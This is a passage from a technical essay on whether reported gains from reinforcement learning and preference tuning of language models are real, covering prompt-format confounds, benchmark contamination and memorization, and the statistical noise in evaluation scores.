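| Random rewards (Shao) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 |
| One problem (Wang) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 |
| Confidence (Prabhudesai) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 0.0 | 91.6 | 64.5 |
| Confidence (Zhao) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |
| Confidence (Zhao) | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.1 | 79.2 |
| Confidence, on programming problems only (Zhao) | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.1 | 74.3 |

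The zero in the third row doesn't measure the model's arithmetic. Prabhudesai and colleagues explain that the untrained mathematical models often struggled to follow instructions, and their GSM8K prompt asked for the answer after four hash signs. After training, the model still scored 27 points below what Qwen's developers had measured without that training.

In the last row, training on programming problems lowers the arithmetic score by nearly five points against the higher baseline. It looks like transfer only against the lower baseline, where the score appears to rise by seven points. Zhao and colleagues also report transfer in the other direction. After training on mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 0 to 9.9 percent. They note that this model had previously produced repetitive text, so the gain may partly come from reducing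 the repetition.

According to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* by Baobao Algorithm Notes, the complaints about the other three papers mostly concern temperature. One of those papers used Qwen3 at temperature 0, against the advice in the model's documentation.

The analysis also has a weakness, because it compares scores from different test procedures. Qwen's developers put worked examples in their prompts, which the trained models apparently didn't get. Chandak and colleagues admit that this isn't entirely fair, but they argue that training for better reasoning should at least raise scores more than a few examples in the prompt do. More seriously, they didn't retest the trained models. A procedure that lifts the untrained model from 49.4 to 64.3 might also lift the trained one by 15 points, leaving the gain intact. I expect a smaller lift, since the training has probably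 fixed some of the same problems already, but we can't know without testing both models under both procedures.

The papers therefore haven't established how large their gains are, though the gains may still be real. Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same procedure to test three other versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning. Those versions scored between 76.5 and 79.4 on MATH-500, well above the model's 64.3 without that training.

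### How the criticized researchers treat format

The closest thing to a reply is a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, in which the Spurious Rewards team says its results hold across several prompts. The team also reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its score with Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as the model gained from training with random rewards. This supports the team's view that the model has abilities that are easy to bring out, but it equally supports the critics' point that changing the prompt can do much of what the training did. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues themselves say such gains on Qwen models do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

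In their original paper, Prabhudesai and colleagues controlled for format by training the same models with a reward for following the answer format, whether or not the answer was right. Their confidence reward did better in 21 of 25 comparisons, and they concluded from this that the models had learned to reason better. But for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the format reward produced nearly the whole gain, raising the score from 0.5 to 56.5 percent, compared with 57.7 for the confidence reward. And the format reward brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to 28.0 percent on GSM8K, far below the 91.6 that Yang and colleagues report. Evidently the format reward hadn't fixed all of the model's problems with the test, so the confidence reward's advantage could still be due to format.

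Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues tested put a box in 60 percent of its MATH-500 answers and scored 36.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning on about 1,200 problems raised the share of boxed answers to 100 percent and the score to 73.6. When they instead rewarded every readable answer, right or wrong, the score reached 65.0. So about three quarters of the gain required no information about which answers were correct.

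Wang and colleagues then asked another language model whether the right answer appeared anywhere in each response, boxed or not. It found 35.8 percent of the untrained model's responses correct, almost the same as the usual grading program, so the program wasn't overlooking many correct answers. They point instead to repetition, which affected about 40 percent of this model's responses and may have kept it from reaching a final result. A better prompt might therefore have removed this gain, though a better grader wouldn't have. Format also doesn't explain the whole gain, because in their run on a single problem the score rose from 69.8 to 74.0 after the share of boxed answers had stopped growing.

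### Comparing scores with and without worked examples

Wang and colleagues also put their single training problem, with a solution the model had written itself, into the prompt of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. This raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0 to 75.4, most of the way to the 79.2 it reached after training on the same problem.

A simple way to check whether format explains a preference-tuned model's lead is to score both models with zero-shot prompts and again with few-shot ones. If the tuned model leads by a similar margin both times, format is a less likely explanation. If its lead disappears with few-shot prompts, the tuning probably taught something that the worked examples also supply, such as where to put the answer or how to set out the steps.

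If the gap closes because the starting checkpoint's score rises, the result fits the format explanation. If it closes because the tuned model's score falls, the examples may not suit a model tuned for conversation, and the original gain could still be real.

The choice of examples matters too. With four standard examples from Qwen's developers, the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 59.2, and using just one of them slightly lowered the smaller model's score. A tester should therefore try several sets before concluding that examples don't close the gap. Since worked solutions can improve reasoning as well as layout, it would also help to include a set on another subject, such as history questions with boxed answers. If that set closes a gap in mathematics, the gap came mostly from layout.

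By this test, the larger models' gains in Anthropic's 2022 study seem to come mainly from format, because they vanished with few-shot prompts. They are weak evidence of new knowledge or skill.

### How the same problem creates false losses

Format can also hide an improvement. Suppose the scoring program can read 95 percent of the starting checkpoint's answers, and half of those are right, for a score of 47.5 percent. After tuning, the model answers in a more conversational style, and the program can read only 80 percent of its answers. Of those, 55 percent are right, so the score falls to 44 percent, even though the model may have become better at the problems.

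Meng and colleagues suspected that mismatched chat templates contributed to the GSM8K losses in their SimPO experiments. A model tuned only on chat may respond to a plain list of questions and answers with an introduction, bold type and a closing offer of help, and the grading program may then pick out the wrong number. To check, one could grade the original answers by hand and then run both models again with the template from training. If hand grading removes the loss, the grading program was at fault. If the loss disappears only in the new run, the template affected what the model wrote.

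Refusals are another possible cause. A model tuned to be harmless may decline a chemistry or medical question that it could answer, and the program will count the refusal as wrong. The refusal makes the model less useful to anyone who needs the answer, but it isn't evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

### A fair procedure

Both models need a chance to show what they can do, which one shared prompt doesn't provide. A better test goes like this:

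1. Before looking at any scores, write a list of perhaps eight formats. It should include the template from preference tuning, a plain template, prompts with and without worked examples, and more than one way of marking the final answer.
2. Give both models the same generous length limit and number of attempts. Choose the temperature separately for each model, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend.
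3. Try every format with both models on a set of practice questions, and pick the best one for each model.
4. Run all the formats on the real test. The main result compares the two models in the formats already chosen for them.
5. Use the same grading method for both, and have a person read a sample of the answers that it rejects.

The practice questions have to be separate from the test questions because the best of eight scores is partly luck. A model whose scores vary more between formats can gain more from that luck, so choosing the format on the test questions could favour one model.

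Here is how the results might look for the earlier example, in which the score rose from 42 to 55 percent. The numbers are invented:

| Format | Starting checkpoint | Tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | 42 | 55 | +13 |
| Plain template, no examples | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Chat template, four examples | 53 | 56 | +3 |
| Plain template, four examples | 55 | 52 | −3 |

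If the formats chosen using the practice questions are the plain template with examples for the starting checkpoint and the chat template with examples for the tuned model, the gain is one point. A team that tested both models only in the first format would report a 13-point gain, and a team that used only the last would report a loss. The spread across formats also falls, from 13 points for the starting checkpoint to six for the tuned model. Handling different prompts better would help users, but it is not the same as being better at arithmetic.

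Mehta recommends publishing the average along with the share of readable answers and the range from the worst to the best format. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends also reporting the exact template, the decoding settings, the order of the questions and the number of prompts tried. Control runs need the same treatment, because a model trained on shuffled labels may also have learned the chat template and may do best in a different format from the starting checkpoint.

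The success of meaningless placeholder text shows that an untried format may always raise the baseline further. A team can therefore claim only that its tuned model beat the starting checkpoint's best score among the formats it tried. That claim becomes more convincing as the team tries more formats.

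## Looking for test questions in the training data

A fair test format doesn't help if the model was trained on the test questions. If they were in the preference data, the tuned model was trained on them and the starting checkpoint may not have been. If they were in the pretraining data, both models were trained on them, but contamination still inflates the difference between their scores if tuning makes the model better at retrieving answers it had already memorized.

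### TruthfulQA inside UltraFeedback

In the best-known case of the first route, Cui and colleagues deliberately put all of TruthfulQA's questions into UltraFeedback to teach truthfulness. Those 817 questions make up a little over 1 percent of the dataset's prompts. TruthfulQA's answer key probably influenced the labels too. Cui and colleagues chose TruthfulQA and FLAN prompts for judging honesty because both come with reference answers, which make it easier for GPT-4 to tell whether a model was right to sound confident.

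They checked for contamination from only three test sets, AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, and removed 48 samples that shared a run of 13 words with them. There were too many other benchmarks to check, so they advised researchers to screen the data against their own tests before using it.

In 2023 Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, reported the TruthfulQA problem to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Posting as natolambert, in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, he warned that the chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta and a model his institute was building had both been trained on UltraFeedback, which probably inflated their scores. The leaderboard's staff asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity.

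Cleaned versions of UltraFeedback followed. *Preference datasets for DPO*, a list from the data company Argilla, includes one made to remove the TruthfulQA prompts, and the Allen Institute released another. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo mentions both and asks the makers of a model trained on an older copy whether they had filtered it or planned a clean successor. Because several versions are in circulation, readers can't tell from the name "UltraFeedback" in a paper whether the model trained on the TruthfulQA prompts. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the dataset as widely used, so this still matters for new work.

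Contamination also matters for the SimPO study, where TruthfulQA scores rose in 33 of 36 runs. Meng and colleagues cite the original UltraFeedback paper and follow Zephyr's training recipe, which suggests they used a contaminated copy of the dataset but doesn't prove it. Contamination is therefore only a possible cause of the gains. Searching the exact training files for TruthfulQA's 817 questions would show whether the copy was contaminated, but not whether contamination caused the gains.

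### How much of the gain contamination explains

Meng and colleagues were surprised by the TruthfulQA gains and suggested that the preference data contain examples that emphasize truthfulness. In the runs that used UltraFeedback's own answers and GPT-4's judgements, scores rose by an average of 8 points for Mistral and 10 for Llama. In the Instruct runs, where the models wrote new answers and a ranking model chose between them, the average gains were half a point for Mistral and 5 points for Llama. One would expect this difference if GPT-4's labels had leaked some of the test's answers. But the Instruct models had already been tuned much more, so they may have had less to gain.

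The main evidence against contamination as a full explanation is that other datasets also raised truthfulness. In the main comparison by Ivison and colleagues, HH-RLHF raised it by 9 points and StackExchange by 11, not far below the 13 points from the better version of UltraFeedback. SHP-2, another large web collection, added nearly 6. In experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, a dataset of only programming problems raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9 points. It would be surprising if all of these datasets contained the test questions.

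HH-RLHF and StackExchange had many more pairs than UltraFeedback, though. When they were cut to the same size, HH-RLHF lost most of its gain and StackExchange lost all of it. Only Nectar still came close to UltraFeedback, with a gain of 11.5 points. Nectar would be good evidence against contamination if it contained no TruthfulQA questions, but it would have to be searched to establish that, since, like UltraFeedback, it overlaps with at least one other benchmark.

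The UltraFeedback set that Ivison and colleagues used has 3,059 fewer entries than the original has prompts, and Lambert, who had reported the contamination, was a co-author. They may have used a cleaned copy, although the missing entries could also be pairs that GPT-4 scored as ties. If the copy was clean, UltraFeedback can produce its full 13-point gain without the test questions, and contamination matters much less than the overlap suggests.

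Even without contamination, a higher TruthfulQA score may not mean that a model is more truthful. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, describes a flaw in the multiple-choice versions that could let models score well without knowing the answers. It also reports that models performed much the same on a corrected version, so this shortcut probably explains little. One commenter thought a shortcut or two might remain.

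### Overlap in data for reward models

Text that nobody copied from a test can also contaminate training data. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built about 80,000 preference pairs for training reward models. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The RewardBench team then told Liu, Zeng and colleagues that about 5,000 of their prompts might overlap with the test.

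Most of these came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated with Llama 3.1 405B. The method gives a chat model only the opening marker of a user's message, and the model generates the message itself. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them. If so, a developer who uses a language model to generate new prompts could still get test questions.

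Liu and colleagues ran the RewardBench team's search script on three datasets. It looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words:

| Dataset | Training prompts that match | RewardBench prompts that match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 445 | 460 |

Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained the reward models. The average RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference. They suspect that many of the removed pairs had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's criteria for a good answer. Overlapping prompts therefore show that a model could have learned from the test, but not that its score is too high.

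RewardBench measures how well a reward model judges answers, so this finding doesn't directly affect gains in mathematics or coding. It matters for transfer claims because the same datasets supply prompts for preference tuning, and few teams check them against every test they report.

### Answers memorized during pretraining

Pretraining data come largely from the web, where many benchmarks are easy to find. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an overlap of 12.4 percent for HellaSwag and 1.6 percent for CommonsenseQA, both multiple-choice tests. In most cases the answer appeared alongside the question. The matches clustered on certain websites, so excluding those sites from the training data might remove many of them.

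Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in what a model writes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different group from *Mirage or Method?*, did this by cutting off test questions partway through. In one example, two models were given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, which is about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

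They repeated this on whole benchmarks. With the first 60 percent of each question as the prompt, the models reproduced the rest word for word in the following share of cases:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

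Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6 percent of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose questions appeared after the Qwen models, Qwen scored 2 percent and Llama 1 percent. Qwen's sharp drop is hard to explain unless the models had been trained on many of the MATH-500 questions.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether memorization explains why random rewards improved Qwen's MATH-500 score. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five or ten steps. Because the answers are often long decimals that models rarely match exactly, they gave partial credit for close answers. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards and rewards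 for a common wrong answer made training unstable and brought only small gains, which faded on the longer problems. Rewarding wrong answers in general quickly ruined performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude from this that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, caused the gains on MATH-500. They make a convincing case that Qwen had seen the questions, but a weaker one that this caused the gains. Long decimal arithmetic is very different from competition problems, so random rewards might fail on it for reasons other than the lack of memorized answers. Mao and colleagues also found large gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized.

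As further evidence, Wu and colleagues report that Qwen's responses to MATH-500 changed less during training than its responses to the arithmetic problems. With random rewards, the similarity between responses before and after training was 0.60 for MATH-500 and about 0.25 for arithmetic, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the gap was almost as wide with accurate rewards (0.56 against roughly 0.2), so most of it seems to come from the kind of problem. The prompt format also mattered. Before training, Qwen did much better on MATH-500 without the chat template, and much of the apparent gain from training only brought it up to that level.

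### A search for the memorized answers inside the model

A 2026 follow-up, *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall in the model's probabilities. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$ after seeing everything before it. If a model gives every token in an answer a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gives each one 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1.

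When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text, including the questions, rose. The model became more certain of the answers but worse at predicting the text around them. Both perplexities rose in Llama and OLMo, which showed no memorization in the partial-question test. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of memorization as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

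To find where recall happens, the researchers copied the internal activity of the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked whether the correct answers returned. This worked well up to layer 20 but much less well from layer 21 on. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. By strengthening or weakening certain units in these layers, they could raise or lower the effect of contamination on the model's performance.

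The main weakness is how the researchers chose the memorized questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a model can also start getting a question right through better formatting or luck. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, their clean comparison, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. The researchers attribute that gain to formatting and elicitation. Their results therefore support recall as part of the explanation for Qwen, but don't show how large a part.

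Neither of these studies used preference tuning, and it isn't known whether DPO or RLHF on ordinary chat prompts brings out memorized answers in the same way. Memorized answers could have contributed to the gains in mathematics that Zhu and colleagues reported, because one of their starting models is built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and their tests include MATH-500.

### Matching runs of words

The usual way to search training data for test questions is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. A program removes punctuation and, usually, differences in capitalization, then checks whether any n-gram in a test question occurs in the training data.

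Take this invented question: "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in all?" It has 23 words, and therefore 16 overlapping 8-grams and 11 overlapping 13-grams. Suppose the preference data contain one of these prompts:

| Prompt in the preference data | Longest shared run | 8-gram match | 13-gram match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Help me with this." followed by the exact question | 23 words | yes | yes |
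| "A baker sells 15 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the evening. How many loaves does she sell in all?" | 10 words | yes | no |
| "In the morning a baker sold a dozen loaves, and after lunch she sold double that number. What was her total?" | 3 words | no | no |

The third prompt has the same numbers and answer as the test question, so it would help a model more than the second would, but neither search finds it. The searches also miss test questions that have been translated into another language. Searching for a shorter n-gram finds more near-copies but also flags stock phrases such as "which of the following statements is true about the", so a person has to read the matches.

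A search for long n-grams can miss an exact copy of a short question. Many TruthfulQA questions have fewer than 13 words, so a strict 13-gram search of the questions alone would have missed these in UltraFeedback. Lambert reports that 8-gram searches found overlaps between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, between Evol-CodeAlpaca and HumanEval, and between NuminaMath and MATH.

*SmolTulu* (2024) gives an example of useful reporting by listing the overlap between the Tülu 3 preference mixture and 17 benchmarks. The rate was 0.61 percent for TruthfulQA, or about five questions, 0.69 percent for MMLU, 2.72 percent for PopQA, a test of factual recall, and zero for GSM8K and HumanEval. With so little overlap, direct copying from the preference data is unlikely to explain a large gain on those tests. The figures don't rule out reworded questions, and they don't cover pretraining data.

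*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a study of how to select documents for pretraining, reports a more thorough check. The researchers searched for 13-grams from 12 benchmarks, using the passage and answer options as well as the question, which helps with short questions. They then removed the overlap from the training data and, separately, left the overlapping questions out of the score. Their conclusion that the trained model "cannot have memorized the items" is too strong, because a paraphrase would have survived both steps.

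Searching by meaning instead of exact words can find some paraphrases. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, picks out the training texts and test questions that are closest to each other, and passes those pairs to a person or a language model to judge. This also finds many ordinary problems that resemble a test question. Someone has to set a rule for what counts as contamination rather than practice, and should do so before seeing how the rule affects the score.

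### Asking the model to finish the question

When the training data are secret, the partial-question test is the best substitute for a search. A high completion rate is strong evidence that a model saw the questions, provided that it is well above the rate on new questions of the same kind. The comparison is needed because the last few words of a question are sometimes easy to guess. Given the first 80 percent of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama each completed 5 percent of LiveMathBench questions exactly, though neither is likely to have seen them.

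A low rate is weaker evidence because a model may have been trained on a translation or paraphrase, or may be able to reproduce an answer but not the question. Chat models may also respond to half a question with a request for clarification, so it is better to run the test without a chat template.

Testing whether a model can complete benchmark questions is a poor way to find contamination in preference data. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the two answers, given the prompt, but doesn't train the model to write the prompt. After DPO on UltraFeedback, a model might have learned which answers TruthfulQA accepts and still be unable to complete any of its questions. A low completion rate therefore doesn't remove the need to search the preference data.

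### Using new questions

Questions written after a model's training can't have been in its data. For a preference-tuned model, the questions have to be newer than the pretraining data, the preference data, and any model that wrote or judged the answers in the preference data. Otherwise a model such as GPT-4 could pass on test material from its own training data through its labels.

Memorizing the old questions can't explain a gain that also appears on new ones. If the gain disappears, the model may have memorized the old questions, or the new test may be harder or cover different topics. New competitions also have few questions. The AIME has only 30 a year, so one answer changes the score by more than three percentage points.

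A program can generate thousands of test questions, but they tend to test a narrow skill. A good compromise is to change the numbers, names or conditions in the original benchmark's questions. The new version stays close to the old one in topic and difficulty, but a memorized answer is usually wrong. Lambert describes altered versions of MATH made for this purpose. If preference tuning raises the score by eight points on the original but only two on the altered version, much of the gain probably depends on familiarity with the original. The altered version could still overstate the model's skill if the model has learned the questions' templates.

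### Comparing gains on overlapping and clean questions

If a search finds that only part of a test overlaps with the preference data, a team can compare the gains on the two parts. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 test questions also occur in the preference data:

| Questions | Right before tuning | Right after tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 overlapping | 50 | 80 | 30 points |
| 900 clean | 450 | 468 | 2 points |
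| All 1,000 | 500 | 548 | 4.8 points |

The overall gain is nearly five points, but 30 of the 48 additional correct answers come from a tenth of the test. The team should report the two-point gain on the clean questions as its main result. If the gain had been about five points on both parts, copied questions would be an unlikely explanation, though undetected paraphrases among the "clean" questions could also make the two gains similar.

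The comparison has to use gains, not just final scores, because the overlapping questions may already be easier. Even then, tuning may have improved the answers to these questions without the overlap. To check, the team can replace the overlapping prompts in the preference data with similar ones that aren't in the test, train a second model from the same starting checkpoint, and score both models on the same 100 questions. If the second model also gains 30 points, seeing the exact questions wasn't the cause.

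Of the two comparisons, only retraining is possible for TruthfulQA and the original UltraFeedback, because the whole test is in the data and there are no clean questions to set aside. A team would have to run the same tuning on the original data and on a copy with the TruthfulQA prompts replaced by others, then see how much of the TruthfulQA gain remains.

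## Measuring the noise from questions, sampling and training seeds

A gain that persists under a fair format and after a search for copied questions can still be luck. If a tuned model scores two points higher than its control on GSM8K, the control might have scored higher with a different set of questions, another round of answers or another training run.

*Question noise* comes from the choice of test questions. GSM8K's 1,319 problems stand in for all the similar problems its writers could have included, and a different set might suit one of the models better. *Sampling noise* comes from randomness in a model's answers. At any temperature above 0, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Seed noise* comes from random choices in training, such as the order of the data. A new training seed changes these choices and produces a slightly different model.

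A transfer claim is about a kind of training, so it has to hold when that training is repeated with different seeds. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore seed noise, because those models won't be retrained.

### The error in one score

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between it and the score the model would get on unlimited questions of the same kind. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, with one attempt at each,

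$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At 60 percent accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 points on GSM8K, 3.8 on HumanEval and 8.9 on the AIME's 30 questions. About 95 percent of the time, the measured score lies within two standard errors of the true one. *What Broke & Why* describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7 percent on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6 percent on 500. With 36 questions the margin is about 16 points either way, so the 11-point drop is within the noise.

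The formula covers question noise and sampling noise together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them:

$$\operatorname{Var}[A]=\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

Here $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $x$ is the question, and $\epsilon$ is the random choices the model makes in writing the answer. The first term on the right measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions. The second measures how much its answers to the same question vary.

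Suppose a model solves half of the questions on 90 percent of attempts and the other half on 30 percent. Its average is 60 percent. Each question's success rate is 0.3 above or below that average, so the question term of the variance is $0.3^2=0.09$. The sampling term is the average of $0.9\times0.1$ and $0.3\times0.7$, which is 0.15. The total is 0.24, the same as $0.6\times0.4$. With ten attempts per question, the sampling term falls to 0.015, but the question term stays at 0.09, and only adding more questions can reduce its effect.

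Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, with sampling noise dominating at 0.8 and question noise at 0.2. A model that always gives the same answer to a question is still right or wrong partly by luck.

### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose a team tunes one model on real preferences and a control on shuffled labels, then tests each once on GSM8K. The control gets 792 questions right (60.0 percent) and the tuned model gets 822 (62.3 percent). The tuned model solves 120 questions that the control gets wrong, but it fails on 90 that the control solves.

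Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the 2.3-point difference. But both models answered the same questions, and most hard questions are hard for both. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking only at the questions on which the models disagree. With $g$ gains and $l$ losses,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{N}}=\frac{1}{1319}\sqrt{210-\frac{30^2}{1319}}\approx 0.011,$$

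or 1.1 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives $z\approx2.1$, just over the usual threshold of 1.96. If the models were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would appear about 4 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the true difference runs from 0.1 to 4.4 points.

A quick version of the calculation is $z\approx(g-l)/\sqrt{g+l}$, here $30/\sqrt{210}$. The same net gain of 30 questions would give a $z$ of only 1.1 if it came from 400 gains and 370 losses, so readers can't judge the difference if a paper reports only the two scores. The formula also limits how large $z$ can be when the net change is small. In *RoadMapper*, the model got three fewer MATH-500 questions right after DPO. Even if it lost those three and gained none, the magnitude of $z$ would be only 1.7. With so few changes an exact calculation is better, and it gives 25 percent, the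 chance that three fair coin tosses all land the same way.

When a paper gives only scores, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For the Llama 3 8B models in the SimPO study and in *LSC-DPO*, this standard error is about 1.4 points on GSM8K. DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO each raised the score in one study and lowered it in the other, always by more than twice the standard error, so question and sampling noise are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

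The calculation treats the questions as independent draws from a larger population. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all, which makes the true error larger than the calculated one. The calculation also holds the prompt format fixed, although scores vary with format too, and it assumes that the team didn't pick GSM8K from many tests because the result looked good.

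### What pairing and repeated answers can achieve

HumanEval is small enough to show how much the method matters. For two models that each solve about half of the tasks, Wang gives these figures in points:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per task | 4 | 8 |
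| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

A five-point gain on HumanEval is weak evidence if a team tests each model only once, but it can be convincing if the team averages many answers per task and compares the models task by task.

The combination works because sampling noise is usually the larger part of the noise in a paired comparison. On MATH-500, Wang found that the question part of the standard error was typically less than half the sampling part. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per problem, $z$ was 1.7. Averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

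Testers should keep the result for each question, even if they only want to know the sampling noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, Wang estimated the sampling noise first from the five total scores and then from the results for individual questions. The estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

Average accuracy over repeated samples can rise just because a model gives its most common answer more often. Suppose one model gives the right answer to each question on 60 percent of attempts and another on 90 percent. The 30-point gap is real, but if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100 percent. Preference tuning tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers, so even a highly significant rise in average accuracy may reflect only that reduction.

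### Small tests and changing test conditions

Small gains are hardest to detect on competition tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate the answers, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper end must be a range of scores, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently sampled answers can't exceed 9.1 points. In their main results, models that scored above 20 percent on AIME 2024 had standard deviations of 3 to 9 points, which is still enough to hide most reported gains.

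They recommend at least ten test runs on such small benchmarks. By that standard, most versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning were no better than the original. Developers of three such versions, called Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent, but in the new tests these models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME 2024, against 28.7 for the original.

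DeepScaleR, another version of the same model, did improve, from 28.7 to 37.0. Ten runs are enough to show that it is better on those 30 questions, but they don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions. Its similar gain on AIME 2025, from 22.3 to 30.3, is stronger evidence.

Test conditions can also change the scores. Changing the temperature shifted average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens before each draw, shifted them by up to 8. Running the same model on five computing clusters produced differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. The hardware may not explain all of that, because even if each cluster's score were an average of ten runs, chance alone would typically spread the five scores over about four points. Still, testing both models on the same machines with the same software takes little effort.

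### Adding the training run

The 2.3-point difference in the GSM8K example came from one tuned model and one control. Suppose that retraining either of them would shift its whole score up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. Independent errors add as squares, so the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{1.1^2+1^2+1^2}\approx1.8,$$

and $z$ falls from 2.1 to about 1.3. The team could still say that this tuned model probably beats this control, but not that real preferences beat shuffled ones.

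If the comparison were with a fixed starting checkpoint, only the tuned model would vary between runs, and both the standard error and $z$ would be about 1.5. That supports a claim about tuning this particular checkpoint, but the checkpoint also came from a training run. *Tulu 3* repeated the supervised fine-tuning of its 70-billion-parameter model with three seeds, got average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and used the best run as the starting point for preference tuning. Comparing the final model with the 70.0 run would have credited DPO with 2.6 points that came from the difference between seeds.

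The figure of 1 point has to exclude noise that the paired calculation already contains. The 120 gains and 90 losses already reflect any individual answers that a new seed flips at random, but they can't reflect a seed's effect on the model's general ability at arithmetic. Retraining a model several times and comparing the scores, the usual way to measure seed noise, mixes the two. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points on GSM8K over three seeds, for a small Gemma model that learned from its own answers. By Wang's approximations, sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which would leave roughly 0.9 for the training after subtracting variances.

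Wang warns against replacing the question-level calculation with a few retraining runs. All the retrained models face the same questions, so the spread between their scores doesn't measure question noise. Suppose two models each give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions every time, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would give the same scores, but on 100 new questions either score could easily move by five points.

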